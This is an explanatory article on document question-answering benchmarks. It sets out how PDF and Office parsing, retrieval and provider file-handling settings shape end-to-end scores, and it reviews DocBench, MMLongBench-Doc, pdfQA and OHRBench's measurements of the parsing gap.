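# Document question answering benchmarks: separating how well a model reads from how well its files are parsed

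## What stands between a file and a model's answer?

Document question answering is the task of answering questions from the contents of a document, such as an annual report, a contract or a spreadsheet. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, now do a lot of this work. Researchers measure their performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Some benchmarks test only reading and give the model clean text with each question. Others are end-to-end tests, which start from the raw file, usually a PDF or an office document, and score only the final answer. People cite both kinds of score as evidence of how well a model reads, but end-to-end scores are weaker evidence because a lot of other software processes the file before the model answers.

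Reading skill is how often a model answers correctly when given the complete and correct text of the evidence. The pipeline is all the software between the file and the model's answer. It nearly always includes a parser, which turns the file into text, tables and structure for the model. For long documents, it usually also includes retrieval, which finds the relevant pages or passages before the model answers.

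Suppose a shipping company's annual report lists revenue of 418, 356 and 227 million dollars for three regions. A benchmark asks for the total, which is 1,001 million, and the system answers 996 million. The parser may have misread 418 as 413, and the model then added the three numbers correctly. Retrieval may have returned last year's table, whose figures of 402, 349 and 245 also add up to 996. Or the model may have received the right figures and added them incorrectly. The benchmark records the same wrong answer in all three cases, but only the addition error counts against the model's reading skill. If the parser misread the 8, a model with better arithmetic would still answer 996.

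The error can also be in the benchmark's answer key. If the person who compiled the key worked from a bad transcription and wrote down 996, a system that correctly answers 1,001 loses the point.

A score averaged over many questions doesn't show whether a system's errors come from parsing, retrieval or reading. Suppose, as a rough model, that a system answers a question correctly only if the parser delivers the evidence intact, retrieval finds it, and the model then reads it correctly. If these steps succeed independently in 90, 80 and 95 percent of cases, the system scores 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68.4 percent. A system with rates of 95, 90 and 80 percent gets the same score, though its model is a much worse reader. In real pipelines the stages aren't independent, because a strong model can sometimes repair a garbled table from context or may know the answer without the document, and this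 makes the score harder to interpret.

Researchers pull the causes apart by replacing one stage at a time with a perfect version. Gold text is a transcription of the document that people have checked, or that comes from its source file. Oracle pages are the pages that hold the evidence, which the researcher hands to the model so that it need not search. The parsing gap is then a subtraction:

parsing gap = score with gold text − score with a parser's output

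for the same model and the same questions. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions from gold text and 65 from a parser's output has a parsing gap of 15 points.

### What a file holds

Adobe designed the PDF for viewing and exchanging pages that look the same on any computer. As Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues explain in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), a PDF that came straight from a word processor stores each character with its place on the page, but nothing that marks a line as a heading or groups lines into a paragraph. *pdfPapers* (2021), which describes tools for pulling phrases out of scientific papers, notes that a single paragraph may also consist of several parts that the viewer draws in arbitrary sequence. Software has to infer paragraphs from position, spacing and fonts. Tables are harder to recover, because what a person sees as a cell is often just a number at coordinates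 that line up with a heading further up the page. Some PDFs do carry tags that mark their structure, but a parser can't count on finding them.

Many PDFs contain an embedded text layer, the machine-readable characters that are copied when someone selects text. This layer may be missing or wrong. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a study of automated answer grading, lists custom fonts and unusual encodings as common causes of errors. They make characters come out as the wrong symbols, or not at all, while the page looks fine on screen.

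A scanned PDF has the same file extension as a digital one, but it holds a picture of each page and possibly no text. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads characters from an image of a page, and many scanned PDFs carry a text layer that an earlier OCR program left behind, including its mistakes. The archive behind *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks, consists of US Treasury Bulletins, which are scans of paper up to 1996 and digital PDFs after that. Databricks removed the embedded text layers before testing so that every system had to interpret the pages for itself.

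Since Office 2007, Word, Excel and PowerPoint have saved files by default in Office Open XML, a standard whose specification runs to more than 5,000 pages. These files store structure, including paragraphs, table cells, formulas, sheet names and shapes on slides. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) lists the places where text can appear, which include text boxes, image descriptions, document properties and slide masters as well as the body. When Excel displays a file, it recalculates formulas, applies number formats and hides the rows marked as hidden. The tools that extract text for language models do none of this reliably. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) describes each of them as a partial parser, built for speed or text coverage rather than for reproducing what the Office application shows.

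*FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test on financial workbooks, uses a common spreadsheet conversion in which openpyxl, a Python library, writes every sheet out as comma-separated text. The last stored value replaces each formula. A merged cell keeps its content in the top left corner and the rest of the merged area is blank, so a heading that spans four columns ends up over one. Hidden rows and columns appear like any others, and the text has no row numbers or column letters. A model given this text cannot tell how a figure was calculated or whether it was visible to the person who sent the file. The paper states that its results measure question answering over spreadsheet text, not comprehension of native Excel files. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flattening cell ranges into text can produce wrong answers even for small sheets and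 simple queries. This finding supports the alternative representation that the paper proposes, but the losses in the openpyxl conversion can be checked independently.

Converting a Word file to text usually preserves the body text but loses footnotes, comments and document properties. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) tested plain text extraction and three open-source converters, Docling, Unstructured and docx2python, on the Word questions of a Microsoft benchmark, with the same model answering each time. Every method scored above 0.9 out of 1 on questions about tables, 0.09 on reviewers' comments, and zero on footnotes and document properties. There were only 8 to 14 questions for each feature, but a zero from all four methods is unlikely to be chance. Nothing in the converted text shows that a footnote or comment is missing.

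PowerPoint files are XML, but they store text more like a PDF does. Text sits in separate shapes, each with its own coordinates, and the specification defines no reading order. A converter that outputs the shapes in file order can put a label next to the wrong box. Hidden slides are skipped in the slide show but stay in the file, so a converter that ignores the hidden setting will include them like any other slide.

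### Routes from the file to the model

The oldest method is to extract the embedded text layer with a library such as PyPDF or PDFMiner. This takes very little compute, and when the layer is good the characters are exact, but the formatting is lost. In a PDF test, Zhao, Pandey and Misra found that plain extraction located the right words in 107 of 126 cases and recovered the formatting in none. The method typically fails by losing order and structure, so that two columns run together or a table becomes a string of numbers. On a scan without a text layer, it returns nothing.

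The text that extraction tools produce can also differ from the visible page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, ran 16 PDF tools on 25 one-page test files built to cause such differences. The number of files on which a tool's output differed from the page ranged from 9 for Adobe Acrobat to 22 for PDFium, the engine inside Google Chrome. Across all tools and files, this happened in 251 of 400 cases, or 63 percent. This is not an error rate for ordinary documents, because Liu and Ming chose the files for their difficulty, but it does show that none of the 16 tools can replace looking at the page.

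OCR extracts text from scans, and from other files when their text layer is garbled. It typically errs by misreading characters. This rarely matters in running prose, because the model can guess the word, but it matters a great deal in a table, where 413 looks just as plausible as 418.

Newer parsers skip the separate recognition step. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, transcribes the page, marking headings and rebuilding tables. Rangapur and colleagues, who work for the parsing company LlamaIndex, report that compact vision-language models have replaced hand-written rules in most open systems. They find that these models read plain text well but misplace values in tables with merged or irregular cells, drop rows from long tables, and either describe charts or omit them instead of extracting the data. This is a vendor's account of its competitors, written to introduce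 a product that it says does better. Still, misplaced values are hard to catch, because a table can look well formed even when a value is under the wrong column heading.

Any of these methods can supply the text for a parse-then-read pipeline, which passes only the extracted text to the model. The model never sees the page, so it has nothing to check the 413 against, and extraction errors go uncorrected.

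Page-image input means giving the model pictures of the pages instead of extracted text, or along with it. With pictures alone, no program has to guess the reading order or cell boundaries beforehand. The model has to work them out itself, and its typical error is misreading small print or dense figures, which becomes more likely as image resolution drops. Having only pictures also leaves no text to search, which makes it harder to answer metadata questions, those about the file itself, such as its page count or how often a phrase occurs. For instance, *DOCBENCH* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about how many times a report mentions "scientific ethics". The answer is 11, which a program can count quickly if it has the text.

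Sending text and images together lets each make up for the other's weaknesses, and large providers now normally do this for PDFs. It uses more input, and the two sources can conflict. If the embedded text has one number and the image another, the model has to choose between them, and nobody can tell from the answer alone which source it used.

All of this assumes that the whole document fits into the model's context window, the most text or image data it can take in at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* equates a window of one million tokens with about 1,500 pages of text. Longer collections need retrieval, which usually means cutting the parsed text into passages, or chunks, indexing them for search, and sending the model the few that best match the question. Retrieval typically fails by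 returning the wrong chunk, such as last year's figures instead of this year's, or only part of the right one, such as a table row without its header. Because the search runs on the parser's output, it may also miss a passage whose key words were garbled in parsing.

Products mix retrieval with direct input in ways users seldom notice. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the service puts the first 110,000 tokens of a single document's text into the prompt and the rest only into a search index. The exact figure is probably out of date, since the page still discusses OpenAI's o-series models. Under this design, the model always receives a fact on page 5 but receives one on page 400 of the same report only if the search finds it.

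The last route is an agent, a model that works in many steps using tools. The harness is the software that supplies the tools and instructions and lets the model work this way. An agent can run a parser, search the output, look at a page image when a number seems odd, and do arithmetic in code. But it can make poor choices, such as stopping at the first plausible table or trusting whatever extraction library the harness includes. Parsing still matters for agents. Databricks found that giving agents a structured version of its Treasury files, produced by its own commercial parser, raised their scores by 16.1 percent on average. That is a relative gain of about a sixth more correct answers, not 16 percentage points.

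### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with an upload

People who upload a file to a commercial service pick one of these routes without knowing it. The programming interfaces (APIs) of the three large American providers have converged on a similar way of handling PDFs. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes turning each page into an image and placing the page's extracted text beside it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same treatment for every model with vision, and Google's *Document understanding* does so for Gemini 3 models. The limits differ, and the Claude app has its own rules, which Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* covers.

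| Service | How a PDF reaches the model | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | page images and extracted text | 600 pages per request, or 100 if the context window is under 1 million tokens; 128 MB |
| Anthropic, Claude app | text and visuals under 100 pages; text only over 1,000 pages | 500 MB per file, 20 files per chat |
| OpenAI, API | page images and extracted text | 50 MB for all files in a request |
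| Google, Gemini API | page images and embedded text | 1,000 pages or 50 MB |

Default settings can matter as much as the limits. OpenAI lets developers set how much visual detail the model gets from each page. The default is high for GPT-5.6 and later models and low for earlier ones. A benchmark that compares an earlier model with a later one at default settings therefore also compares two image qualities. Google shrinks any page larger than 3072 by 3072 pixels, so scanning at a higher resolution gains nothing.

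The same model can also get different input depending on where it runs. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *PDF support* warns that, through one of Amazon Bedrock's two interfaces, Claude gets page images only if the developer has switched on citations, a feature with no obvious connection to vision. Otherwise it gets only extracted text. Three pages come to about 1,000 tokens in the text-only mode and about 7,000 in the mode that includes page images. A tester who missed the setting would conclude that Claude can't read charts. On Google Cloud, PDF handling also varies by model. The limit is 1,000 pages per file for one model and three for another, and for at least one model OCR of scanned PDFs is off by default.

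In a report with a cover and a table of contents, the page number printed on a page can differ by several from the one a PDF viewer shows, so a question about "page 12" can have two defensible answers. Anthropic advises users of the Claude app to cite the number the viewer shows.

Models receive much less of the content of office files than of PDFs. When a developer sends a Word or PowerPoint file to OpenAI's API, the model gets only the text, without images or charts. The Claude app also extracts only text from files that aren't PDFs. Google's API reads non-PDF files as plain text, which drops charts and formatting. OpenAI advises converting the file to PDF first. This lets the model see the images, but a PDF of a spreadsheet normally shows the results of formulas without the formulas, and leaves out hidden rows.

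Providers treat spreadsheets differently from other files. OpenAI's API parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. A model can't reliably sum a 5,000-row column from that input alone, and OpenAI points developers with such tasks to a tool that runs code. ChatGPT Enterprise normally hands spreadsheets to Python, and the Claude app accepts Excel files only if the user has enabled code execution. *Responses API now has expanded file input types*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, announced direct input of Word, PowerPoint and Excel files only in late February 2026. Anyone who tested OpenAI's models on office files through the API before then had to supply a converter, so their results depend partly on it.

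The Microsoft benchmark that Zhao, Pandey and Misra borrowed shows how far such handling can move a score. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) put questions about native office files to three chatbots through their public websites in April and May 2026. They chose the websites because people upload files there, and they state that the scores apply to the deployed product, not to the model in isolation. On PowerPoint questions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Thinking were nearly level, at 86.6 and 85.9 percent. On Word questions, Claude scored 91.5 percent and GPT-5.5 only 68.7. Part of that difference came from a few narrow features, such as hyperlinks, where GPT-5.5 answered 6 percent of the questions and Claude answered all of them.

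A model that handles slides so well can probably read a web address, and the converter experiment suggests that the addresses were lost in conversion. Zhao and colleagues kept the model fixed at Claude Opus 4.6 and changed only the software that converted the Word files. The model scored 0.06 on 16 hyperlink questions with plain text or Unstructured, and a perfect 1 with Docling or docx2python. The study did not examine ChatGPT's internals, so it cannot prove that OpenAI's converter dropped the addresses. But losing them in conversion is enough to produce a score of 0.06, even from a model that reads every link it receives.

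## How do benchmarks that start from raw files differ from text-only tests?

The simplest tests give the model clean text. SQuAD, from 2016, pairs more than 100,000 questions with paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. QuALITY, from 2022, has multiple-choice questions on stories and articles of several thousand words. In both, the model receives every word in the right order, so a wrong answer is a reading error unless the answer key is incorrect.

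Tests that start from clean text leave out parts of the task. *UDA* (Hui, Lu and Zhang, 2024) notes that datasets like QuALITY contain no tables, and that those built on Wikipedia may overlap with what models already know, which could let a model answer without reading anything. FinQA, a set of questions on company earnings reports, includes tables but supplies the relevant table and the text around it, so a model never has to find the right page of the report. The most common datasets for answering questions from evidence still start from preprocessed text, according to *pdfQA* (Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues, 2026).

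### What the other tests give the model

DocVQA (2021) gives the model an image of a single page. The model has to recognise the characters and make sense of the layout, but each page has only about 150 tokens of text on average. By the end of 2024, many models could score above 95 percent on it, according to *LongDocURL* (Deng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024).

Researchers then moved on to longer documents. For *MMLongBench-Doc*, Ma, Zang and colleagues assembled 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs averaging 47.5 pages. About a third of the questions need evidence from more than one page, and a fifth have no answer in the document. The team dropped 94 questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without the document, to keep memorised knowledge out of the score.

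MMLongBench-Doc consists of PDFs, but in the original 2024 experiments no model received the PDFs themselves. Ma and colleagues gave vision models an image of every page and gave text models the output of Tesseract, an OCR program. Twelve of the 14 vision models did worse than their text-model counterparts, even though the OCR had lost part of the content. Readers therefore can't tell from an MMLongBench-Doc score alone whether the model worked from page images or extracted text.

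LongDocURL goes further in selecting what the model sees. It has 2,325 questions on 396 PDFs of 50 to 150 pages, which were too long for most models in 2024. Deng and colleagues therefore gave vision models images of 30 consecutive pages around the evidence. This is close to supplying oracle pages, because it removes an average of about 56 pages per document that the model would otherwise have to search. Scores also depended heavily on the input. On a fifth of the questions, GPT-4o scored 64.4 from page images, 36.5 from text extracted by one parser and 66.2 from text extracted by another.

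DocBench, published in 2024, is fully end-to-end, because the system under test receives the PDF itself.

Tests over collections add one more step, because the system must first find the right document among many. OfficeQA Pro, which uses an archive of Treasury Bulletins, and MADQA, from 2026, are both tests of this kind. But testers often skip this step. In *DocPilot*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested their document agent on 200 MADQA questions and supplied the relevant documents directly. The agent answered 86.5 percent correctly with GPT-5.4 as its model, but that figure does not measure its ability to find the documents.

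| Kind of test | Example | What the model or system receives | What affects the score besides reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean passage | SQuAD, QuALITY | prepared text | almost nothing |
| Single page | DocVQA | a picture of one page | character recognition, layout |
| Long PDF | MMLongBench-Doc, LongDocURL | page images or extracted text, sometimes only the pages near the evidence | the tester's parser or image settings, length |
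| Whole file | DocBench | the PDF | the whole pipeline |
| Collection | MADQA, OfficeQA Pro | many files | the whole pipeline, plus finding the file |

### Tests that start from Office files

Nearly all of these tests use PDFs or page images. Few start from Word, Excel or PowerPoint files, and in July 2026 Shaik and colleagues described their Office Comprehension Benchmark as the first public one to cover all three in their native formats. Among earlier benchmarks, SlideVQA presents slides as images. SpreadsheetBench uses real Excel files but grades how well a model edits them, and OfficeBench grades automated workflows. OfficeQA Pro contains no Office files, and FinSheet-Bench starts from Excel workbooks but gives the model only converted text.

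The Office Comprehension Benchmark has two parts. The first has 902 questions about particular items in 240 files, such as a formula, a comment or a chart value. A language model drafted these questions and people edited them. Professionals in 12 industries wrote the second part, which has 120 longer tasks on 64 files. Experts also wrote and reviewed about 45 separate claims per task, and a panel of three language models checks whether a system's answer contains each claim.

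Scores on the longer tasks are much lower. GPT-5.5 Thinking got 59.3 percent of the claims right, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.7. On the short Excel questions, the same systems scored 72.6, 71.1 and 61.0 percent. All three scored only between 48 and 58 percent on blocks of cells that look like tables but aren't defined as tables in Excel. Human annotators reached only 45.9 percent on the Excel questions, but this is a weak baseline because one person answered each question in a single pass and the annotators had only general office skills.

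Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't come with file handling as the chatbots do, so Shaik and colleagues supply a harness that extracts the text with Apache Tika, an open-source tool. Using it to compare an open model with ChatGPT therefore also compares Tika with OpenAI's file-handling software.

### Turning passages into files

Writing good questions takes a lot of work. Hui and colleagues avoided most of it by taking questions people had already written for text-first datasets and finding the original documents. They started from five datasets, including FinQA, and ended with 2,965 documents and 29,590 questions in six sets.

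To find the original files behind the old dataset's passages, the researchers searched sites such as Wikipedia and arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, by title, date and document type. They then extracted each file's text with the pypdf library, compared it with the passages and kept only exact matches, with some checking by hand. Finally, they removed damaged files, withdrawn papers and questions without answers.

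Giving a model the whole document instead of an excerpt makes a test much harder, even when the questions stay the same. TAT-DQA, one of UDA's sources, supplied each question with one to three pages from a financial report. UDA pairs the same questions with the full reports, which average 148 pages.

Some questions that are clear next to a single table become ambiguous when asked about a whole file. One of UDA's sample questions is "How many regions have revenues of more than $20,000 thousand?", and the answer is 2. An annual report can break revenue down by region in several tables, for different years or lines of business, and the count may differ between them. A system that counts correctly from another table is marked wrong.

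Schimanski and colleagues gathered 22,866 questions from nine human-annotated datasets, with some of the PDFs coming from UDA, and used a language model to check whether each question still worked for the document as a whole. The check removed 58 percent of them, mostly because they referred to one particular passage or table, as in "What is the value in this table?" Schimanski and colleagues think the filter was too strict and decline to judge the quality of the original datasets. But even if a third of the rejections were wrong, more than a third of all the questions would be unsuited to a whole file.

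UDA's matching step probably also removed some of the files that cause parsers the most trouble. A PDF with a garbled text layer would fail an exact match on its extracted text and drop out unless someone restored it by hand. If many such files dropped out, UDA's documents are easier to parse than an ordinary office archive, and its scores understate the damage that parsing does.

### Writing questions from the source file

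For the other half of pdfQA, Schimanski and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, looking for PDFs that also exist as a structured source file, such as the .tex file behind a scientific paper or the .html version of a financial report. The source serves as the gold text, so nobody has to transcribe the PDF. They wrote the questions from the source and ran the test on the PDF.

To make a question, the software picks a random paragraph and collects 5 to 15 passages or tables that are close to it in the document or similar in meaning. GPT-4.1 writes a question and an answer from these. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checks that the question makes sense for the whole document, that the passages support the answer, and that similar passages elsewhere don't contradict it. A further filter for difficulty left 1,982 of 7,655 questions. Two people checked 200 of these and found 88 percent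 entirely correct, compared with 91 percent of 100 converted older questions.

Because the PDF and the source have the same content, a researcher can measure the parsing gap directly, but the paper doesn't report it for its final questions. Its baseline runs give the models only the text that one parser, PyMuPDF, extracted from each PDF. On a scale from 1 to 5, the open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 4.54 on questions about text and 4.18 on questions about tables, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B averaged 3.84 and 3.12. Both models scored lower on tables, but these runs can't show whether the parser damaged the tables or the models misread them.

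pdfQA's difficulty filter makes it harder to measure how much parsing errors lower accuracy. Schimanski and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the complete source file and dropped every question it answered correctly, which was 67.5 percent of the synthetic questions that had passed the quality checks. Suppose a question asks for one figure in a table with merged headings. GPT-4o-mini can easily find the figure in the .html source, so the question is dropped, even though it would be a good test of parsing because a parser could easily put the figure in the wrong column. The remaining questions are mostly hard to answer even from perfect text. A parsing gap measured on pdfQA would therefore probably be smaller than the gap on everyday questions, many of which are simple lookups.

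### DocBench and the trouble with one total

Zou and colleagues built DocBench in 2024 to test the document features that companies were then adding to their chatbots. They collected 229 PDFs of academic papers, annual reports, government reports, legal publications and front pages of The New York Times. The files average 66 pages, but the front pages are one page each and the annual reports average 192. GPT-4 wrote most of the questions from the files' contents, and human annotators added about 350, mainly of kinds that GPT-4 rarely produced.

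The 1,102 questions fall into four types: 37 percent have answers in running text, 28 percent concern tables and figures, 23 percent concern metadata, and 11 percent are unanswerable, so the right response is to say that the document doesn't contain the answer. Zou and colleagues call the first type "text-only", but these questions also test parsing, because the system still receives the whole PDF.

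DocBench tested 22 systems. Seven were commercial products that accept an uploaded file. The other 15 were parse-then-read pipelines, in which PyMuPDF extracted the text, a numbered placeholder replaced each image, and a language model answered from the result. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 was tested both ways, scoring 69.8 percent with file upload through OpenAI's API and 67.9 percent in the pipeline. The best system overall was KimiChat, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 70.9 percent, and human annotators reached 81.2 percent.

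GPT-4's total score is nearly the same however it gets the file, but its scores by question type differ. Converting the published percentages into numbers of questions makes the comparison easier to follow.

| Question type | Questions | GPT-4, file upload | GPT-4, parse-then-read | Upload's lead in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 412 | 87.9% | 79.1% | +36 |
| Unanswerable | 124 | 37.1% | 70.2% | −41 |
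| All others | 566 | 63.8% | 59.2% | +26 |
| Total | 1,102 | 69.8% | 67.9% | +21 |

The upload system got 62 more questions right where the document held an answer and 41 fewer right where it didn't. The total shows only the net difference of 21 questions, which could be due to chance. The differences within the first two types are far too large to be due to chance.

File upload would suit someone who knows that a figure is in the report and wants it found. A lawyer checking whether a contract contains a termination clause at all would do better with the pipeline, because the upload system gave a wrong response to nearly two thirds of the unanswerable questions.

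Even the order of the two totals depends on how many unanswerable questions the benchmark's builders include. These questions make up 11 percent of DocBench and 21 percent of MMLongBench-Doc. If they made up 21 percent of DocBench and the other types kept their proportions, the pipeline would lead by 68.1 to 66.3. The two would tie at about 16 percent. Nobody knows the share among the questions people really ask, and it must vary a lot between a lawyer and a student.

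Zou and colleagues suggest that the same model behaved so differently either because OpenAI had tuned its upload product in ways that made it worse at reporting that it could not answer, or because GPT-4 follows a text more closely when it is placed directly in the prompt. They tested neither idea. Search could also explain the difference, because a system that searches a file returns the closest passages it can find even when none answers the question, and a model may treat the closest passage as the answer.

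Missing text can also raise the score on unanswerable questions, so that score means little without the score on answerable ones. Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, had the best result of all 22 systems on unanswerable questions, 77.4 percent, but answered only 43.0 percent of the text questions. It could take in only about 8,000 tokens, while DocBench files average 46,000, so in most long files it never received the relevant passage. A model that is missing the passage can do well on unanswerable questions by often replying that the document doesn't say. Some of this may apply to GPT-4 in the pipeline, which had a limit of 128,000 tokens when the average annual report ran to 149,000. KimiChat did well on both kinds, with 87.6 percent on text questions and 71.8 percent on unanswerable ones.

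The text questions also favour the pipeline, because GPT-4 wrote them from text that Zou and colleagues had extracted with PyMuPDF, the library the pipeline uses. If PyMuPDF skipped a paragraph, GPT-4 couldn't write a question about it, so the pipeline never lost a point for missing it. If PyMuPDF garbled a number, the error could appear in both the pipeline's input and the answer key, although reviewers checked the answers and will have caught some of these errors. Despite this advantage, the pipeline scored nearly nine points below the upload system on text questions.

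### Which tests are still in use

DocBench is still in use, but systems have passed its human score. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues reported 83.2 percent for Qwen3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba, and 86.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro inside their DocPilot agent. They used GPT-4o as the grader, while Zou and colleagues used GPT-4, so the new scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2024.

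MMLongBench-Doc remains one of the most common tests of long documents. The official *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* lists 19 models with a best score of 61.9, but higher scores have been published. Liang and colleagues report 64.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and 75.6 for the same model with DocPilot, compared with 65.8 for human experts and 42.8 for GPT-4o, the best model of 2024. Newer models exist, so the true best is probably higher. *SynthDocBench* (2026) points out that scores are still well below those on single pages.

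MMLongBench-Doc shows the same pattern as DocBench. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 60.1 overall and only 31.8 on the unanswerable questions. With DocPilot, which lets the model look through page thumbnails, zoom in, run code and check its answer against the evidence, it scored 73.5 overall and 75.0 on the unanswerable questions. These questions make up a fifth of the benchmark, so declining to answer them more often accounts for about 9 of the 13 points gained. On answerable questions, the score rose only from about 67 to about 73. The answer check seems to matter a lot for declining correctly, since the overall score fell to 64.9 without it.

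LongDocURL is also still in use, mostly as a secondary test alongside others. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) uses both it and MMLongBench-Doc, but notes that all of LongDocURL's documents were created digitally, so the text layer often contains the answer even to a question about a figure. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles scans. The best result in the original paper was GPT-4o's 64.5, against 84.8 for human experts, but it is too old to show what current models can do. Newer scores also need careful interpretation, because Liang and colleagues used LongDocURL to train a small model, and other developers may have done the same.

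In Liang and colleagues' comparison, the best MADQA scores are 86.7 percent for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 86.5 percent for DocPilot, both using GPT-5.4. The margin of error is about five points either way. UDA is now used mainly as source material for pdfQA, whose filters removed about 90 percent of UDA's questions. pdfQA is too new to have a history of scores, and its 1-to-5 scale can't be compared with the percentages of the other tests.

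Newer benchmarks use harder material. On *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test of extra-long documents with human checking throughout, the strongest pipeline reached 44.0 percent. Two models that took in up to a million tokens in a single pass scored 4 to 7 points lower. *XL-DocBench* attributes the low scores mainly to models losing track of sets of items spread across the document and answering when they should decline, rather than to the size of the context window.

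## How much do parsing errors alone lower the score?

The parsing gap directly measures how much parsing errors lower the score, provided that the model, questions, prompt, search method and grading stay fixed. Researchers can also add errors to the text in measured steps to see how quickly the score falls and which errors lower it.

### OHRBench

Such experiments take a lot of work because someone has to correct the gold text by hand. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,261 PDFs with 8,561 pages in *OCR Hinders RAG*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieval. Their benchmark, OHRBench, covers textbooks, law, finance, newspapers, manuals, academic papers and administrative documents, including scans and handwriting. Annotators corrected a first transcription by the commercial parser Mathpix against the pages. Zhang and colleagues published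 a revised version in 2025, with parsers from that year.

GPT-4o wrote the questions from the gold text. Zhang and colleagues discarded every question that GPT-4o could answer without the document. They also had it answer each question ten times with the evidence provided, and kept only questions that produced at least three matching correct answers. After these and other checks, 8,498 of 15,317 questions remained. A capable model can therefore answer the remaining questions from clean text, at least some of the time.

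The test pipeline cuts the text into chunks and searches them with either BM25, which matches words, or BGE-M3, which compares meanings. It passes the two best chunks to a small open model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2-7B, which answers in a few words. Answers are scored with F1, which gives partial credit when some of the words match the answer key. The table shows the average scores across the four combinations of search method and model, grouped by where the evidence appears in the document. Reading-order questions require joining text that continues in another column or after a figure.

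| Source of the text | Running text | Tables | Formulas | Charts | Reading order | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold text | 45.0 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 32.9 | 18.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.6 | 31.1 | 26.1 | 19.0 | 8.8 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 41.4 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 9.3 | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 38.2 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 22.9 | 3.1 | 29.6 |
| Marker | 40.1 | 28.1 | 22.3 | 10.0 | 16.2 | 29.5 |
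| GOT | 35.3 | 22.9 | 20.1 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| Nougat | 33.5 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 22.2 |

Nougat's total comes from the paper's appendix. The main results table lists 14.5, which is too low to be an average of Nougat's scores by type.

With text from the best parser, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the score was 5 points lower than with gold text. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a drop of at least 14 percent, meaning 14 percent of the gold-text score of 36.1, not 14 percentage points.

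The gap is small in points partly because the gold score is low. Even with perfect text, the pipeline earned little more than a third of the available credit, because the answering models are small and the search often missed the right passage. A bad parser can't lower the score on a question the pipeline would have failed anyway. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the search and gave the models the right page, the gold score rose to 43.9 and the gap to 6.4 points, which is still about 15 percent of the gold score.

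The losses differ a lot by type of evidence. With Qwen2.5-VL as the parser, scores fell 4.4 points on questions about running text, 3.5 on tables, and 13.9 on charts, where the loss was more than 40 percent of the gold score. MinerU can't read charts and lost 23.6 points on them. On reading order, MinerU came within a point of gold text because it orders paragraphs by rules, while Qwen2.5-VL lost more than half the score. Charts supply 9 percent of the questions in OHRBench, and a benchmark with more of them would show a larger loss for the same parsers.

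The loss also depends on the type of document. On legal documents, the best parser lost 1.5 points out of 49.6, or 3 percent. On textbooks, the best one lost 6.7 out of 30.5, or 22 percent. The style of the questions seems to matter less. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote 100 questions by hand to sound less like GPT-4o, the relative gap for Qwen2.5-VL fell only from 15 to 14 percent.

The answering model can change the gap even more than the parser does. In an additional test, Zhang and colleagues used text from Microsoft's Azure OCR. With Qwen2-7B answering, it scored 33.8, only 2.4 points below gold, but with Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.9 points. They checked the outputs and suspect that the custom formatting tags Azure inserts lowered Llama's score.

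They also tried Ext2Gen, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training for noisy input. It cut the Azure gap to 4.0 points, which fits the suspicion about the tags. But it widened MinerU's gap to 9.2 points, compared with 5.7 for Qwen2-7B and 7.4 for plain Llama. Ext2Gen answers many more questions from gold text, so it can lose more points when the parser drops the evidence. A parsing gap measured with a weak reader will therefore often understate, in points, the gap for a strong one.

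### Wrong content and inconsistent formatting

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of parsing error. Semantic noise changes the meaning of the text, as when a parser misreads a character or loses a table cell. Formatting noise is inconsistent markup that leaves the meaning unchanged, such as added bold type or a formula written with different but equivalent symbols.

They added formatting errors to the gold text by rule. The rules put random runs of two to five words in bold, italics or underlining, turned short sentences into headings, inserted line breaks, swapped equivalent symbols in formulas and added ruling lines to tables. They applied these changes at rates of 10, 30 and 60 percent, which gave about as many formatting commands per page as real parsers produce.

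To get the content errors that parsers really make, they damaged the page images and parsed them again. They used eight effects, some weak, such as a slight rotation or a paper texture, and some strong, such as shadows, creases and specks. One annotator adjusted the strength of the effects until another could no longer tell which pages had been altered. Mildly damaged pages got one weak effect, moderately damaged pages one strong effect, and severely damaged pages two effects at random. MinerU, GOT and Qwen2.5-VL then parsed all three sets, which made nine versions of the collection.

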